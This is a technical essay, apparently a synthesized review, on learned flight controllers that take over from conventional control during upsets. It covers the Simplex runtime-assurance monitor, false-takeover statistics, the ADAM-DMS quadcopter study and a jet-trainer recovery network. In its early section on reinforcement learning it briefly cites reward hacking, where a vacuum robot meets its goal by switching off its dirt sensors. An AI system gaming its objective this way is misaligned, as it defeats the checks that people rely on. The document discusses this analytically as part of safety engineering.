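# Learned controllers that take over from conventional flight control: switching and assurance

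## How monitors normally guard a learned controller, and what changes when the roles are reversed

A flight control system turns commands from a pilot or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. The elevators pitch the nose up and down, the ailerons roll the aircraft, and the rudder swings the nose left and right. On modern airliners and fighters, a computer does this by following a flight control law, a set of formulas that engineers design from the aircraft's equations of motion and verify by established methods. This is conventional control. Researchers have also trained neural networks to fly aircraft. Nobody can fully predict what a trained network will do, so the usual precaution is to pair it with a simple, trusted monitor that takes control away when the network misbehaves.

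A smaller group of designs reverses these roles. Conventional control flies the aircraft, and a controller that has learned one difficult manoeuvre, such as recovery from a spin, takes over when conventional control is no longer adequate. Designers have to decide when the takeover should happen and show that the aircraft is safer with the learned controller than without it.

### What a flight control law does, and where it stops working

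A control law runs in a loop: many times a second, the computer reads its sensors, compares the readings with the pilot's command and calculates surface deflections to reduce the difference. Suppose the pilot commands five degrees of bank and the aircraft is at three. A simple law deflects the ailerons in proportion to the missing two degrees, minus a term proportional to the roll rate to keep the wings from swinging past the target. Much of the designer's work is choosing those constants of proportion, which requires knowing how strongly a given aileron deflection rolls the aircraft. This effect varies with speed, altitude and angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

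At small angles of attack, lift rises almost in proportion to the angle, and engineers can replace the full equations of motion with linear ones around a set of steady flight conditions. They tune the controller's constants for each condition, interpolate between them and check the loop's stability with standard methods. Past the stall, where the airflow separates from the wing and lift drops, the linear equations are no longer accurate. The forces also begin to depend on how the aircraft reached its current state. Ailerons can lose most of their effect or even roll the aircraft the wrong way, and a small difference between the two wings can start a spin, in which the aircraft falls with its wings stalled while rotating about a vertical axis. Data for such states are scarce, and collecting more in flight is dangerous, so engineers design control laws for the range of states where the aircraft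 should stay. An upset is an unintended departure from the normal range of attitude, angle of attack or speed, and stalls and spins are typical cases.

Even automatic recoveries have limits of this sort. The F-16 fighter carries a system, Auto GCAS, that rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists requirements for this system, including that the recovery must not start when the angle of attack is excessively high or the speed is too low. In those conditions the aircraft may be stalled or close to it, and pulling up hard would make the stall worse or bring it on.

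### Controllers that learn

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error, without anyone writing its formulas. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. At each step the controller receives a description of the current state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, which may be negative. For spin recovery, the designer might reward a falling rate of rotation and penalise lost height. Over many trials, the training procedure adjusts the controller's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to earn as much reward as possible over the long run rather than just at the next step. The policy is commonly a neural network, a large stack of weighted sums whose weights are adjusted during training. The procedure typically chooses the best action found so far but occasionally tries a random one, to avoid settling too early on a mediocre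 policy. The resulting policy depends heavily on how the reward is defined. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA by engineers at Honeywell and SRI International, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean until its sensors detect no more dirt and could satisfy this requirement by switching them off, which researchers call reward hacking.

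A learned controller's weights contain no design that an aviation inspector could review. According to Alves and colleagues, a learned component also typically has no conventional requirement to test against, only the examples from which it learned. Testing alone cannot solve this problem, because civil aviation demands failure rates too low to demonstrate with any feasible number of test flights.

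### The ordinary arrangement

Engineers can guard a learned controller without analysing the inside of its network. The best-known way is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Hobbs and colleagues describe its four parts. An advanced controller flies the aircraft. It may be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot, and it need not be fully verified. A simpler baseline controller, which is verified in the classic version, continuously computes its own command in the background. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state and the advanced controller's proposed command. The decision logic, or switch, passes one of the two commands to the control surfaces.

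The switch has to act early enough, and "early enough" has an exact meaning. Let $A$ be the set of allowed states, those that break no safety rule at this moment. Being in $A$ is not sufficient. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, as Hobbs and colleagues observe, but no brakes will save it. What matters is the recoverable region of a controller $u$, the set of states from which $u$ can bring the vehicle to a settled condition without breaking a rule on the way:

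$$R(u)=\{x : \phi_u(t;x)\in A \text{ for all } 0\le t\le T,\ \text{and}\ \phi_u(T;x)\in B\}$$

Here $\phi_u(t;x)$ is the vehicle's state after $t$ seconds if it starts at $x$ with $u$ in control. $B$ is a small set of allowed states in which $u$ can hold the vehicle indefinitely. For an aircraft, $B$ might be steady level flight at a safe height and speed.

For the car, the region has a simple formula. Let $d$ be the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed towards it, in units where full braking removes one unit of speed per second. Stopping takes a distance of $v^2/2$, so a baseline controller that brakes fully can recover whenever $v^2\le 2d$. At eight units from the wall, it can recover from speeds of up to four units per second.

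With the region in hand, the system repeats the same short routine at every time step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this command would produce one step later.
3. If the predicted state lies inside the baseline controller's recoverable region, the switch lets the command through.
4. If it does not, the switch sends the baseline controller's command instead, while the aircraft is still inside the region.

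The safety argument is by induction: if the aircraft starts inside the recoverable region, every command keeps it there. The monitor lets a command from the advanced controller through only after checking that it keeps the aircraft inside. Commands from the baseline controller also keep it inside, because the region consists of states from which that controller recovers, and every point along a recovery is itself such a state. The argument holds even if the advanced controller issues the worst possible command at every step, so a learned controller can be used in that role without anyone having to trust it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the advanced controller grows more complicated, and that engineers need not repeat it when they retrain or replace that controller.

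The proof applies to a model of the aircraft and no longer holds if the real aircraft behaves very differently. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the arrangement does not remove the need for some confidence in the advanced controller. Even a safe system is of little use if it spends half its time in fallback.

Safety now depends entirely on the monitor, the switch and the baseline controller, so designers try to keep these simple. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends leaving machine learning out of the component that detects danger, because that component needs more assurance than the learned part it monitors. Designers hope a simple monitor will be enough because checking an action can be simpler than deciding on it. Alves and colleagues give the example of landing gear. Software that decides when to raise the wheels may need complex logic, but a monitor could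 simply require that the wheels be up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots, except in emergencies.

The pattern is widespread. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) finds safety monitors in aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites an adaptation of Simplex that switches from a neural controller to one with more assurance but lower performance. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for machines that incorporate very large learned models. They again propose Simplex to keep those machines safe in operation, with a monitor over the learned controller and a verified controller in reserve.

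### Reversing the roles

When the roles are reversed, conventional control flies the aircraft and the learned controller is held in reserve. The recoverable region is $C$ for conventional control and $L$ for the learned controller. A flight state can be in both regions, only in $C$, only in $L$, or in neither, and a takeover has a different effect in each case.

1. The state lies in both $C$ and $L$. Conventional control would have coped, so a transfer here is a false takeover. The aircraft should survive it, since the learned controller can recover from this state too, but the pilot has had a fright for nothing, and the system still has to get through the hand-back, the return of authority to conventional control.
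2. The state lies in $C$ but outside $L$. This too is a false takeover, and it can destroy an aircraft that was in no danger. The case is less far-fetched than it may sound. A network that trained only on spins may have had no practice at all in level cruise, where conventional control is at its best.
3. The state lies in $L$ but outside $C$. Conventional control will lose the aircraft and the learned controller can save it. This is the only case in which the takeover is worth having. If the transfer does not happen in time, that is a missed takeover.
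4. The state lies in neither region. No transfer between the two controllers helps. Height is part of the state, so an aircraft in a spin drifts from case 3 into case 4 simply by falling, and a takeover that comes too late may achieve no more than none at all.

The design is therefore useful only in $L\setminus C$, the states in $L$ that are not in $C$, and physics limits how large that set can be. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the largest region in which some admissible control could keep the system safe. Neither $C$ nor $L$ can extend beyond it. If the conventional controller in the car example brakes at only half strength, for the passengers' comfort, it needs a distance of $v^2$ to stop, so from eight units away it can handle speeds up to about 2.8. A learned controller that had discovered full braking would be useful at speeds between 2.8 and 4. If the conventional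 controller already braked fully, $L\setminus C$ would be empty however much the network was trained. So anyone who proposes a learned recovery has to show both that the network can fly the manoeuvre and that a better conventional law could not.

Reversing the roles makes the untrusted controller the last resort instead of the trusted one, so the inductive safety argument that made Simplex attractive no longer holds. Once the aircraft is outside $C$, its safety depends on its present state being in $L$, and the evidence for that usually comes from trials of the network.

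The monitor's job also changes. In the usual arrangement, a cautious engineer sets the monitor to trip early and accepts lower performance. With the roles reversed, neither early nor late tripping is clearly safe, because tripping early gives the aircraft to the less trusted controller while the trusted one still works, and tripping late uses up height.

One advantage of the reversed arrangement is that engineers can assess separately whether adding the learned controller is harmless and whether it is worthwhile. Until the monitor trips, the aircraft flies under the same control laws it would have had anyway. If the monitor tripped only outside $C$, even a useless learned controller could do no harm, because the aircraft was already lost, leaving aside what a human pilot might have managed. To show that the addition is harmless, engineers must therefore show that takeovers inside $C$ are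 very rare, which depends on the monitor and the switch and hardly involves the network. They also need evidence about $L$ to show that the addition is worth having, but a recovery that works nine times in ten might be good enough for that purpose.

A known method can also keep a safety guarantee when the reserve controller is untrusted. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the reserve controller proposes a complete recovery path before the next command goes through, and the monitor simulates that path. If the path breaks no rule and ends in a safe set, the system stores it. Otherwise, the system can fall back on the last path that passed. The proposals can therefore come from any black box, including a neural network, because a bad proposal only makes the aircraft follow an earlier path that passed. It is doubtful how much of this carries over to upsets, because the method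 always needs a checked path in store and a model accurate enough to check it with. An aircraft that a gust or a failure has thrown into a spin may have neither, because the stored path began from a state that the aircraft is no longer in, and simulations are least accurate beyond the stall.

### "Never Give Up"

The case for accepting an untrusted controller as a last resort starts from the fact that conventional automation disconnects when it reaches its limits. According to Aerospace America, airliners fly themselves well until something unexpected happens, and then a pilot takes control, usually without drama. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International and a co-author of the NASA report, is more critical of the handover. In the slides for a talk, *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, he writes that automation "dumps a difficult situation in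 the pilot's lap, without warning". Under the heading "Never Give Up", he describes an alternative in which automation stays engaged and does the best it can, even outside the conditions it has been certified for.

His main example is Air France flight 447. In 2009, while the aircraft was cruising at high altitude over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the forward-facing probes used to measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board. Alves and colleagues explain that no option was truly safe, because at that height the wing stalls at a speed only slightly below the one at which shock waves begin to shake the aircraft, and without airspeed data nobody can be sure of staying between the two. The recommended procedure for pilots is to hold pitch and thrust constant. Automation could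 do the same, perhaps slightly better by using the last good airspeed reading and the current groundspeed, but no one could certify the result as safe.

This is a strong argument for automation that stays engaged, but a weaker one for a learned controller, because holding pitch and thrust constant requires no learning. The case for learning would have to rest on the stall that followed. Within about two minutes the aircraft was deep in a stall, and its normal control laws provided no way to recover.

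The other example in the NASA report is closer to the reversed arrangement. In 1989 United Airlines flight 232 lost all its hydraulic power, and with it the control surfaces, and the pilots steered towards Sioux City by running the engines at different thrusts. Alves and colleagues suggest that an automated aircraft could do this with an adaptive controller, which adjusts its own parameters in flight, but they say it could not be certified as safe. The adaptive controller would take over anyway, because conventional control would no longer work and relying on it would be worse. An adaptive controller does not necessarily use reinforcement learning, so this example only resembles the reversed arrangement. The report's sections on machine learning and monitoring describe the ordinary arrangement, in which a monitor blocks a learned system's unsafe actions or restricts it to a narrower range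 of behaviour. Those sections do not name the reverse or use the word "inverted".

Alves and colleagues think regulators should relax certification requirements for such emergencies, but they see two dangers. Manufacturers might use the relaxed rules to escape strict certification in difficult cases that still need it, and the emergency mode might switch on when there is no emergency. Rushby calls the first danger the "getout" and the second, which is a false takeover, the "trap". The proposed protection is an independent monitor that checks the state of the whole aircraft against explicit rules of safe flight. This fits the division of labour above, because the less anyone can prove about the emergency controller, the more depends on the component that decides when to use it.

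It also matters what the learned controller would replace. According to Alves and colleagues, current safety analyses mostly assume that disconnecting the automation and giving the aircraft to the pilot is safe. They add that the industry has never done a failure analysis of a pilot, as it routinely does for equipment. The present last resort is therefore unverified too, although pilots have licences, training and a long record behind them. In an upset, the fair comparison for a network is with a startled pilot who has a few seconds to work out what has gone wrong. An aircraft with nobody on board may have no alternative to the network.

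The same report raises a serious objection to using learning for this purpose. It predicts that machine learning will be brittle in unforeseen circumstances, and says of systems that have learned emergency procedures that "they learn only the ones they have seen". Emergencies are especially likely to be novel, so a learned controller would be the last resort in the situations where its training helps least. The objection seems to me decisive for now against a learned general-purpose emergency pilot.

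This objection is weaker for a controller that handles one named manoeuvre, because a simulator can produce thousands of spins and tumbles. The doubt is then whether the simulated ones behave like real ones.

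## A quadcopter that hands control to a learned recovery controller

Between 2019 and 2021, Dynamic Object Language Labs, a small American company, built a complete example of the reversed arrangement for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The system, called ADAM-DMS, has flown only in simulation. In *Assured Autonomy Using Dynamic Monitors and Simulation (ADAM DMS)*, Robertson and Manghwani (2022) describe a quadcopter that flies under a standard autopilot until a neural network predicts a crash. A learned controller then takes over, stops the fall and returns the craft to the autopilot. The contract ended with some of the experiments unfinished. Other groups have since used learned controllers to recover real quadcopters in flight.

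A quadcopter has four rotors and no control surfaces. It tilts when the rotors on one side spin faster than those on the other. The thrust acts along the craft's own vertical axis, so at a tilt of $\theta$ only a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the thrust opposes gravity. That fraction is half at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, the rotors push the craft towards the ground.

In the scenario behind ADAM-DMS, a quadcopter flies past a building and a gust catches one side and flips it. According to Robertson and Manghwani, the built-in controller then fails to restore stable flight even from a great height, while a skilled pilot in manual mode can often save the same craft. So the conventional controller fails in some states from which recovery is physically possible. Their report does not show that recovery requires learning, because it compares the learned controller only with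 the stock autopilot, not with a conventional controller designed for recovery.

### The four parts

The conventional controller is ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software that also flies real drones. It can hold a hover, fly between waypoints and keep the drone stable while a pilot steers with a joystick. ADAM-DMS treats it as a black box.

The monitor is a small neural network whose single output predicts whether the craft will crash if ArduPilot stays in charge. Its six inputs, three accelerations and three rates of rotation, all come from the inertial measurement unit, the craft's package of motion sensors.

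When the monitor trips, the switch, which Robertson and Manghwani call the "Big Switch", sends the recovery controller's commands to the rotors and discards ArduPilot's. The recovery controller sets the four rotor speeds directly, including negative speeds, which reverse the thrust. Every few milliseconds it looks up the latest sensor data in its policy and selects a command. Once the craft is back in its normal region, the Big Switch returns control to ArduPilot.

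The developers used two simulators. One runs ArduPilot inside Gazebo, a detailed robot simulator that simulates wind but is hard to run faster than real time. The other is a crude Python model without wind. It runs many times faster, so it suits trial-and-error learning.

### Training the monitor

Robertson and Manghwani defined danger by when ArduPilot crashed in simulation. In each trial, the simulated craft takes off, climbs to a set height and settles. The program then knocks it to a chosen roll and pitch, each between -40 and 40, and ArduPilot tries to recover. The data set includes the inertial readings from each trial and whether the craft crashed or recovered. They repeated this in five wind conditions, from still air to 4 metres per second, and collected just over a million readings. Wind made little difference, which they attributed to the craft moving with the air around it. However,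 the winds were steady, and only the knock represents the gust in the scenario.

The report gives no unit for the range of -40 to 40. If the unit is degrees, the results are puzzling, because 40 degrees is not an extreme tilt for a quadcopter, yet about 57% of the readings in still air came from trials that ended in a crash. Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, describe a small quadcopter that routinely passed 70 degrees in aggressive but normal flights. Perhaps the knock did more than tilt the craft, or perhaps ArduPilot was poorly tuned for this simulated vehicle. If the tuning was poor, improving it might remove part of the dangerous region without a learned controller.

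The developers trained the network on 10,000 readings drawn at random from each wind condition, keeping the proportion of crashes the same as in the full set, and tested it on the rest. It classified between 91.37% and 93.19% of the test readings correctly, depending on the wind. Guessing "crash" every time would have been correct for about 57% of the readings in still air.

The published figures give the network's accuracy but not how its errors divide between false alarms and missed crashes, which have different consequences. In still air, the network got 6.81% of readings wrong. If all of these errors were false alarms, it raised them on 15.8% of the safe readings; if all were misses, it overlooked 12% of the dangerous ones.

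The random split also makes the score hard to trust. A falling quadcopter produces nearly identical readings milliseconds apart, all with the same label, and a split by reading can put some of them in the training data and others in the test data. The report does not give the spacing of the knocks, but if the grid used steps of one, there were 6,561 knocks per wind condition and about 27 readings from each in still air. Roughly four trials in five would then have supplied at least one training reading, and most of the test readings would have come from falls that were also in the training data. Splitting by trial, with all readings from one fall kept in the same set, would have avoided the problem. The accuracy on new falls is probably lower than 91%, by an unknown amount.

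The monitor's inputs also limit what it can detect. An accelerometer registers thrust and air resistance but not gravity, so a single reading can be the same for a quadcopter tilted 60 degrees as for one in level hover, if the thrust is the same and the tilted craft is not rotating. The inputs also omit height, which determines whether there is room to recover. Robertson and Manghwani acknowledge the general difficulty that the monitor has only sensor readings, whereas they can set the simulated craft's exact state. A monitor with an estimate of the direction of gravity, or a short history of readings, would have more information.

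### How many takeovers would be warranted

An accuracy of about 92% sounds respectable until one considers how rare real emergencies are. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the monitor is wrong 8% of the time in both directions, and that one in every 100,000 independent decisions concerns a truly dangerous state. The probability that an alarm is justified is then

$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.92\times10^{-5}}{0.92\times10^{-5}+0.08\times(1-10^{-5})}\approx\frac{1}{8{,}700}$$

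Only about one takeover in 8,700 is warranted. At ten decisions a second, a real emergency would arise about once every 2.8 hours, while false alarms would occur about once a second. For even half the takeovers to be warranted, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8% to about one in 109,000.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars, where collisions are so rare that few alarms precede one, even with a sensitive detector and a low false-alarm rate.

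The illustration may be unfair to ADAM-DMS because it uses an error rate measured just after someone had knocked the craft sideways. Most of a real flight is calm, with readings far from the boundary, and the monitor might almost never trip in those conditions. It might also trip constantly in fast turns, which the trials did not include. The report has no false-alarm figure for ordinary flight, which would be the most useful number for this design.

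Designers can reduce false takeovers by waiting for several alarms in a row. The table continues the illustration, assuming that errors are independent between readings and that a dangerous state persists once it begins.

| Consecutive alarms required | False takeovers per 100,000 decisions | Chance that a real emergency triggers a takeover at the earliest opportunity | Average number of readings before takeover in a real emergency |
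|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 92% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 640 | 85% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 51 | 78% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 72% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 66% | 6.5 |

Most takeovers are warranted only when five alarms are required, but this requirement delays the takeover. At ten readings a second, the average wait is about 0.55 seconds from the first reading. In that time, a quadcopter in free fall drops 1.5 metres, and one that is upside down with its rotors still at hover thrust drops about 3 metres.

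The independence assumption is also too favorable. When readings come milliseconds apart, a network that misclassifies one will probably misclassify the next several. In the worst case, five alarms carry no more information than one, and the quadcopter loses height waiting for them without avoiding a single false takeover. Spacing the readings further apart makes the errors more independent but lengthens the fall.

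Van Beers and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, found this trade-off in recordings of real quadcopters. They examined recurrent neural networks, which process sequences of readings, that an earlier study had trained to predict loss of control. These networks raised the alarm before the dangerous manoeuvre had started in 6 to 32 of 49 flights, depending on the network. The Delft team's own detector did so in one, but it gave less warning, about 0.44 seconds on average. It measures how closely each sample of the rotor-speed signal resembles the one before, which increases as a control loop nears instability, and compares results over windows of up to 1.5 seconds. On another quadcopter, the detector caught all 34 losses of control but also raised an alarm in 2 of 11 normal flights. It needs an instability that builds up gradually, so it would not help with the sudden knocks in ADAM-DMS.

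Learned monitors for other kinds of robot have similar trouble. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports false-alarm rates in simulation of 8.2% to 8.9% for a monitor that keeps learning after deployment, and 19% to 37% under what it calls compound drift. These rates are the share of successful runs with a false alarm, which is much better than 8% per reading. Even so, a monitor with such a rate may be of little use. In one test in *RESCUE* (2026), the robot failed in about 14% of runs, and the monitor caught 88% of the failures. When every alarm made the robot stop and start again, the monitor would have broken even with false alarms in about 1% of successful runs, but the actual rate was 7.25%. The events an aircraft's monitor has to detect are far rarer than the failures in this test.

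How many false alarms a designer can accept depends on how much harm each one does. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, where needless stops are acceptable because they keep the doors from closing on a person. A false takeover in flight is more serious. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (2020) warns that a false alarm can cause instability in a system that would otherwise have stayed safe and stable. This is a real concern for the ADAM-DMS recovery controller because its practice episodes began outside ArduPilot's safe region and counted as successes on reaching it, so the controller had little chance to learn to fly a craft that was already safe.

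### Learning outward from the edge

Robertson and Manghwani started training with the easiest failures, because a learner that starts with violent tumbles will crash nearly every time and learn little from failures that all look alike. They had already mapped roll and pitch on a grid, with green points where ArduPilot recovers and red points where it crashes. They picked a red point next to a green one and ran episodes from there. In each episode, the craft took off, climbed high enough to leave room for mistakes, and was knocked off balance. The learned controller then tried to bring it back into the green region. A crash ended the episode in failure.

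Once the controller could handle that point, they moved to a neighbouring one, where most of the earlier solution still applied. The first success took several days of trials. Later points went much faster, but the whole process took weeks. The early recoveries were, in the report's words, "laughably haphazard", with the craft flailing before it levelled out. The recoveries became more direct with further training.

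The recovery policy is closer to a lookup table than to a neural network. A table requires the designer to cut the continuous range of states into cells and to store the estimated value of each action in each cell. If the cells are too large, one cell may contain both states where an action saves the craft and states where the same action destroys it. If they are too small, their number explodes and learning takes impossibly long. ADAM-DMS forms its cells from experience instead. It records each step as a point made up of the old state, the action and the new state, and sorts the points into clusters. It splits a cluster whenever two separate descriptions of the points are shorter in total than one:

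$$DL(C_1)+DL(C_2)<DL(C_1\cup C_2)$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two parts of the cluster, and $DL$ is the description length, the number of bits needed to record where the points lie, given a bell curve fitted to each cluster. The algorithm first tries cuts at right angles to the direction in which the points spread most. Afterwards it merges any fragments that take fewer bits to describe together than separately. As a result, the parts of the state space where outcomes differ have more clusters than the rest.

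The controller learned two ways to recover from a nearly inverted position. It can rotate the craft all the way back to upright, or settle it into stable inverted flight with the rotors running in reverse. Inverted flight is much quicker to reach from there, which can prevent a crash near the ground. If rotating upright took 0.8 seconds and settling upside down took 0.2 (illustrative figures), a craft in free fall would drop about 3.1 metres while rotating upright, but only 0.2 metres while settling upside down, before it began to slow its descent.

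Robertson and Manghwani left risk out of the reward because including it would have made learning very slow. Instead, the controller learns several paths to stable flight and how much time and height each one uses, and a planner chooses among them during the flight. At low altitude, the planner prefers a path in which the craft flies inverted, climbs inverted, and makes a half-turn to upright only once it has enough height. The half-turn is essential because ArduPilot can fly only upright and would soon crash a craft that it received upside down.

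The report also suggests replacing the two-colour map with three zones. Green would still mean that the built-in controller can cope. Orange would mean that only the learned controller can, which covers the states in $L$ but outside $C$. Red would now mean that neither can, and a separate monitor for red states might let designers limit the damage. One weakness of the scheme is that green also includes states that the learned controller could not handle.

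The developers did not build the monitor for unrecoverable states because they found no such states "given sufficient altitude". But every orientation outside the green zone becomes unrecoverable below some height, and the existing monitor cannot detect this because it has no height input. Without a monitor for unrecoverable states, the system always attempts a recovery, even when stopping the rotors before hitting the ground would be better.

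The most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of a success rate for the recoveries. The report states that the finished policy can recover the quadcopter from any configuration, and it illustrates an easy case and an inverted one. Its closest indication of frequency is a remark that, late in training, someone watching the screen for a few minutes would see a recovery. It gives no count of test episodes, breakdown by starting position or average height loss. ADAM-DMS therefore shows that the parts can work together in simulation, but not how reliably.

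### From the simulator to a real craft

The developers had planned to train the controller in the crude simulator, refine it in Gazebo and then use the same methods to adapt it to a physical quadcopter. The contract ended before they had completed the Gazebo step. For the last step, they planned to let the learned controller observe normal flight and continually correct its model. If the real craft needed slightly more thrust to hover than the simulated one, the controller could adjust without endangering the craft.

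This should work for differences that show up in level flight, such as extra weight or a worn motor. It is less convincing for a recovery, because a hover does not reveal how much thrust a propeller gives in reverse or how air flows through the rotors in a fast tumble.

Other teams have since transferred learned recoveries from simulation to real quadcopters, and one had done so earlier. In *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning*, Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues (2017) threw a real quadcopter into the air upside down at 5 metres per second, and a neural network steadied it. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a network to get a quadcopter with reversible rotors off the ground from any resting position and make it hover. A quadcopter lying on its back needs reverse thrust because ordinary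 rotors can only push it into the ground. Training took about 30 minutes on a desktop computer that ran 2,048 simulated craft in parallel, compared with weeks for ADAM-DMS. The network succeeded in 95% of 5,000 simulated episodes. In trials on the real craft, half of which started upside down, the network succeeded in ten out of ten without disturbances, eight out of ten in wind and eight out of ten with added weight.

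The network used by Zhao and colleagues outputs a total thrust and rotation rates, which a conventional controller converts into rotor speeds. When they had the network set the rotor speeds directly, as the ADAM-DMS recovery controller does, success in simulation fell to 69%. A learned recovery controller apparently benefits from keeping the innermost layer of conventional control. However, their system has no monitor and no hand-back, and the network controls the craft from takeoff.

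### Giving control back

The Big Switch ignores commands from whichever controller is deselected. The developers wrote both the switch and the learned controller, so the switch can signal to the learned controller that it has been deselected. ArduPilot has no input for such a signal, so it keeps receiving sensor data and calculating commands while another controller causes the motion in that data. Robertson and Manghwani warn that ArduPilot may command sudden, violent movements when it regains control.

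This can happen because many conventional control laws add up the error over time as well as reacting to the present error, so that a small but persistent deviation eventually produces a larger correction. Suppose such a law is trying to hold the craft level while another controller keeps it at a 30-degree bank for two seconds. The law's corrections have no effect, and the running total reaches 60 degree-seconds. When the law regains control, it applies the accumulated correction to a craft that may already be level and rolls it to the other side. Engineers call this integrator windup, and van Beers and colleagues list it among the causes of loss of control in quadcopters.

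A designer with access to the conventional controller can reset the total before handing control back, but if the controller is a black box, the switch has to work around the problem from outside. Robertson and Manghwani suggest phasing in the transition, but they treat the details as part of adapting ADAM-DMS to each new machine and do not describe what they did for the quadcopter.

A later experiment with real hardware shows how important this step is. In *REFLEX*, Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues (2026) flew a soft-framed quadcopter into a wall at about 5 metres per second. Its conventional autopilot was PX4, another widely used open-source system. After such an impact the craft can bounce back at 4 metres per second or more, but PX4 rejects the correct velocity measurements because they differ too much from its predictions. Its velocity estimate stays near zero, and it steers using that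 wrong estimate. The learned controller takes over at the impact and levels the craft without using position or velocity estimates. After 0.3 seconds the system resets PX4's estimates. It then returns control to PX4 once three conditions have held continuously for a tenth of a second: the tilt is below 20 degrees, the craft is rotating slowly, and the velocity estimate roughly agrees with the measurements.

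With this system the quadcopter recovered from 19 of 22 impacts, compared with 1 of 14 under PX4 alone. At 3 metres per second it recovered from 9 of 11 with the system and 10 of 15 under PX4 alone, too small a difference to be meaningful with so few trials. Part of the benefit may come from the reset rather than from learning. Hermeler and colleagues cite a 2015 system that recovered thrown quadcopters by first levelling them and then restoring their estimates, and they say their network has yet to be compared with a classical recovery controller using the same reset. The trials also did not test a learned monitor. Motion-capture cameras triggered the takeover when the quadcopter crossed a line just in front of the wall, so false takeovers could not occur.

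In all three failures at 5 metres per second, the learned manoeuvre worked and the craft passed every check, but PX4's conventional controller lost control of the nearly level craft after the hand-back. In two of them, PX4's velocity estimate went wrong again and pointed in the wrong direction, and in one of these PX4 drove the craft back towards the wall. In the third, the estimate showed a slight descent while the craft was climbing at 2.5 metres per second.

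These failures expose a weakness in the green zone of ADAM-DMS. Robertson and Manghwani mapped the zone in trials where ArduPilot had been in control throughout, with its running totals and estimates intact, and their system hands control back when the aircraft re-enters it. But whether a conventional controller can cope depends on its internal state as well as the aircraft's motion. ArduPilot may therefore be unable to cope with a state in the green zone if it has just spent two seconds issuing commands that had no effect.

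## A jet trainer in which the pilot calls on the learned recovery

In a pilot-activated recovery system, the pilot does the monitor's job of deciding when to switch controllers. A pilot who has lost track of the horizon presses a button, and the flight computer returns the aircraft to level flight. Such systems are older than learned controllers. Air Combat Command's *Pilot Operational Procedures—F-117A* (1995) has a section on the one in that stealth attack aircraft, and the US Air Force's F-16s received one in 2014. In *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, the flight surgeon Rocky Jedick describes trying the F-16 system. At about 20,000 feet, the pilot rolled the aircraft upside down, let it dive at 30 degrees and pressed the button, and the computer took control at once.

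Engineers at Turkish Aerospace have trained a neural network to recover the Hürjet from an upset when the pilot calls on it (Demir, Cilan and colleagues, 2026, *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*). The Hürjet is a single-engine jet trainer with two seats, one behind the other, and first flew in April 2023 (Turkish Aerospace, *HÜRJET*). The network has flown only in simulation, on the company's own flight model of the aircraft.

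### The task and the training method

The network has to bring the roll angle, $\phi$, and the flight-path angle, $\gamma$, to zero. The flight-path angle is the angle between the aircraft's direction of travel and the horizontal. It can differ from the angle of the nose, because an aircraft can sink with its nose up.

Aviation manuals have usually defined an upset as a pitch of more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, or a bank of more than 45 degrees. Demir and colleagues count any departure from level flight, since the pilot may press the button at any time. If its training did include mild states, the Hürjet network should handle a needless takeover better than the recovery controller in ADAM-DMS, which was trained only on recoveries from dangerous ones.

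The network outputs only aileron and elevator stick commands, which the company's experts judged sufficient. It controls neither rudder nor throttle, a severe restriction for a system meant to handle spins as well as stalls, because the standard way to stop a spin relies on the rudder. The inputs describe the aircraft's state and match those of the classical recovery controller, so that the two can be compared fairly. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (Cilan, Demir and colleagues, 2026) lists typical inputs for a related network that flies loops and rolls: altitude, airspeed, attitude, rates of rotation, control surface positions, the previous command and the remaining errors.

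The training method, soft actor-critic, trains two kinds of network together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow a given command in a given state. The program stores each simulated step and repeatedly draws random batches from the stored steps. With each batch, it corrects the critic's estimates using the recorded rewards, then adjusts the actor to favour commands with higher estimated reward. The word "soft" refers to a bonus for varied commands, which encourages exploration during training. An aircraft would carry only the actor, here a small network with two layers of 64 units. Demir and colleagues also tried two other popular methods, PPO and TD3, and found that soft actor-critic did better.

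### The reward

For each angle, the reward falls from one towards zero as the error grows:

$$r=1-\frac{e/s}{1+e/s}=\frac{s}{s+e}$$

Here $e$ is the absolute error and $s$ is a scale factor, the error at which the reward has dropped to half. Apart from any overall scaling, the reward for one time step is

$$R=0.25\,r_\phi+0.75\,r_\gamma-0.1\,c_a-0.1\,c_e$$

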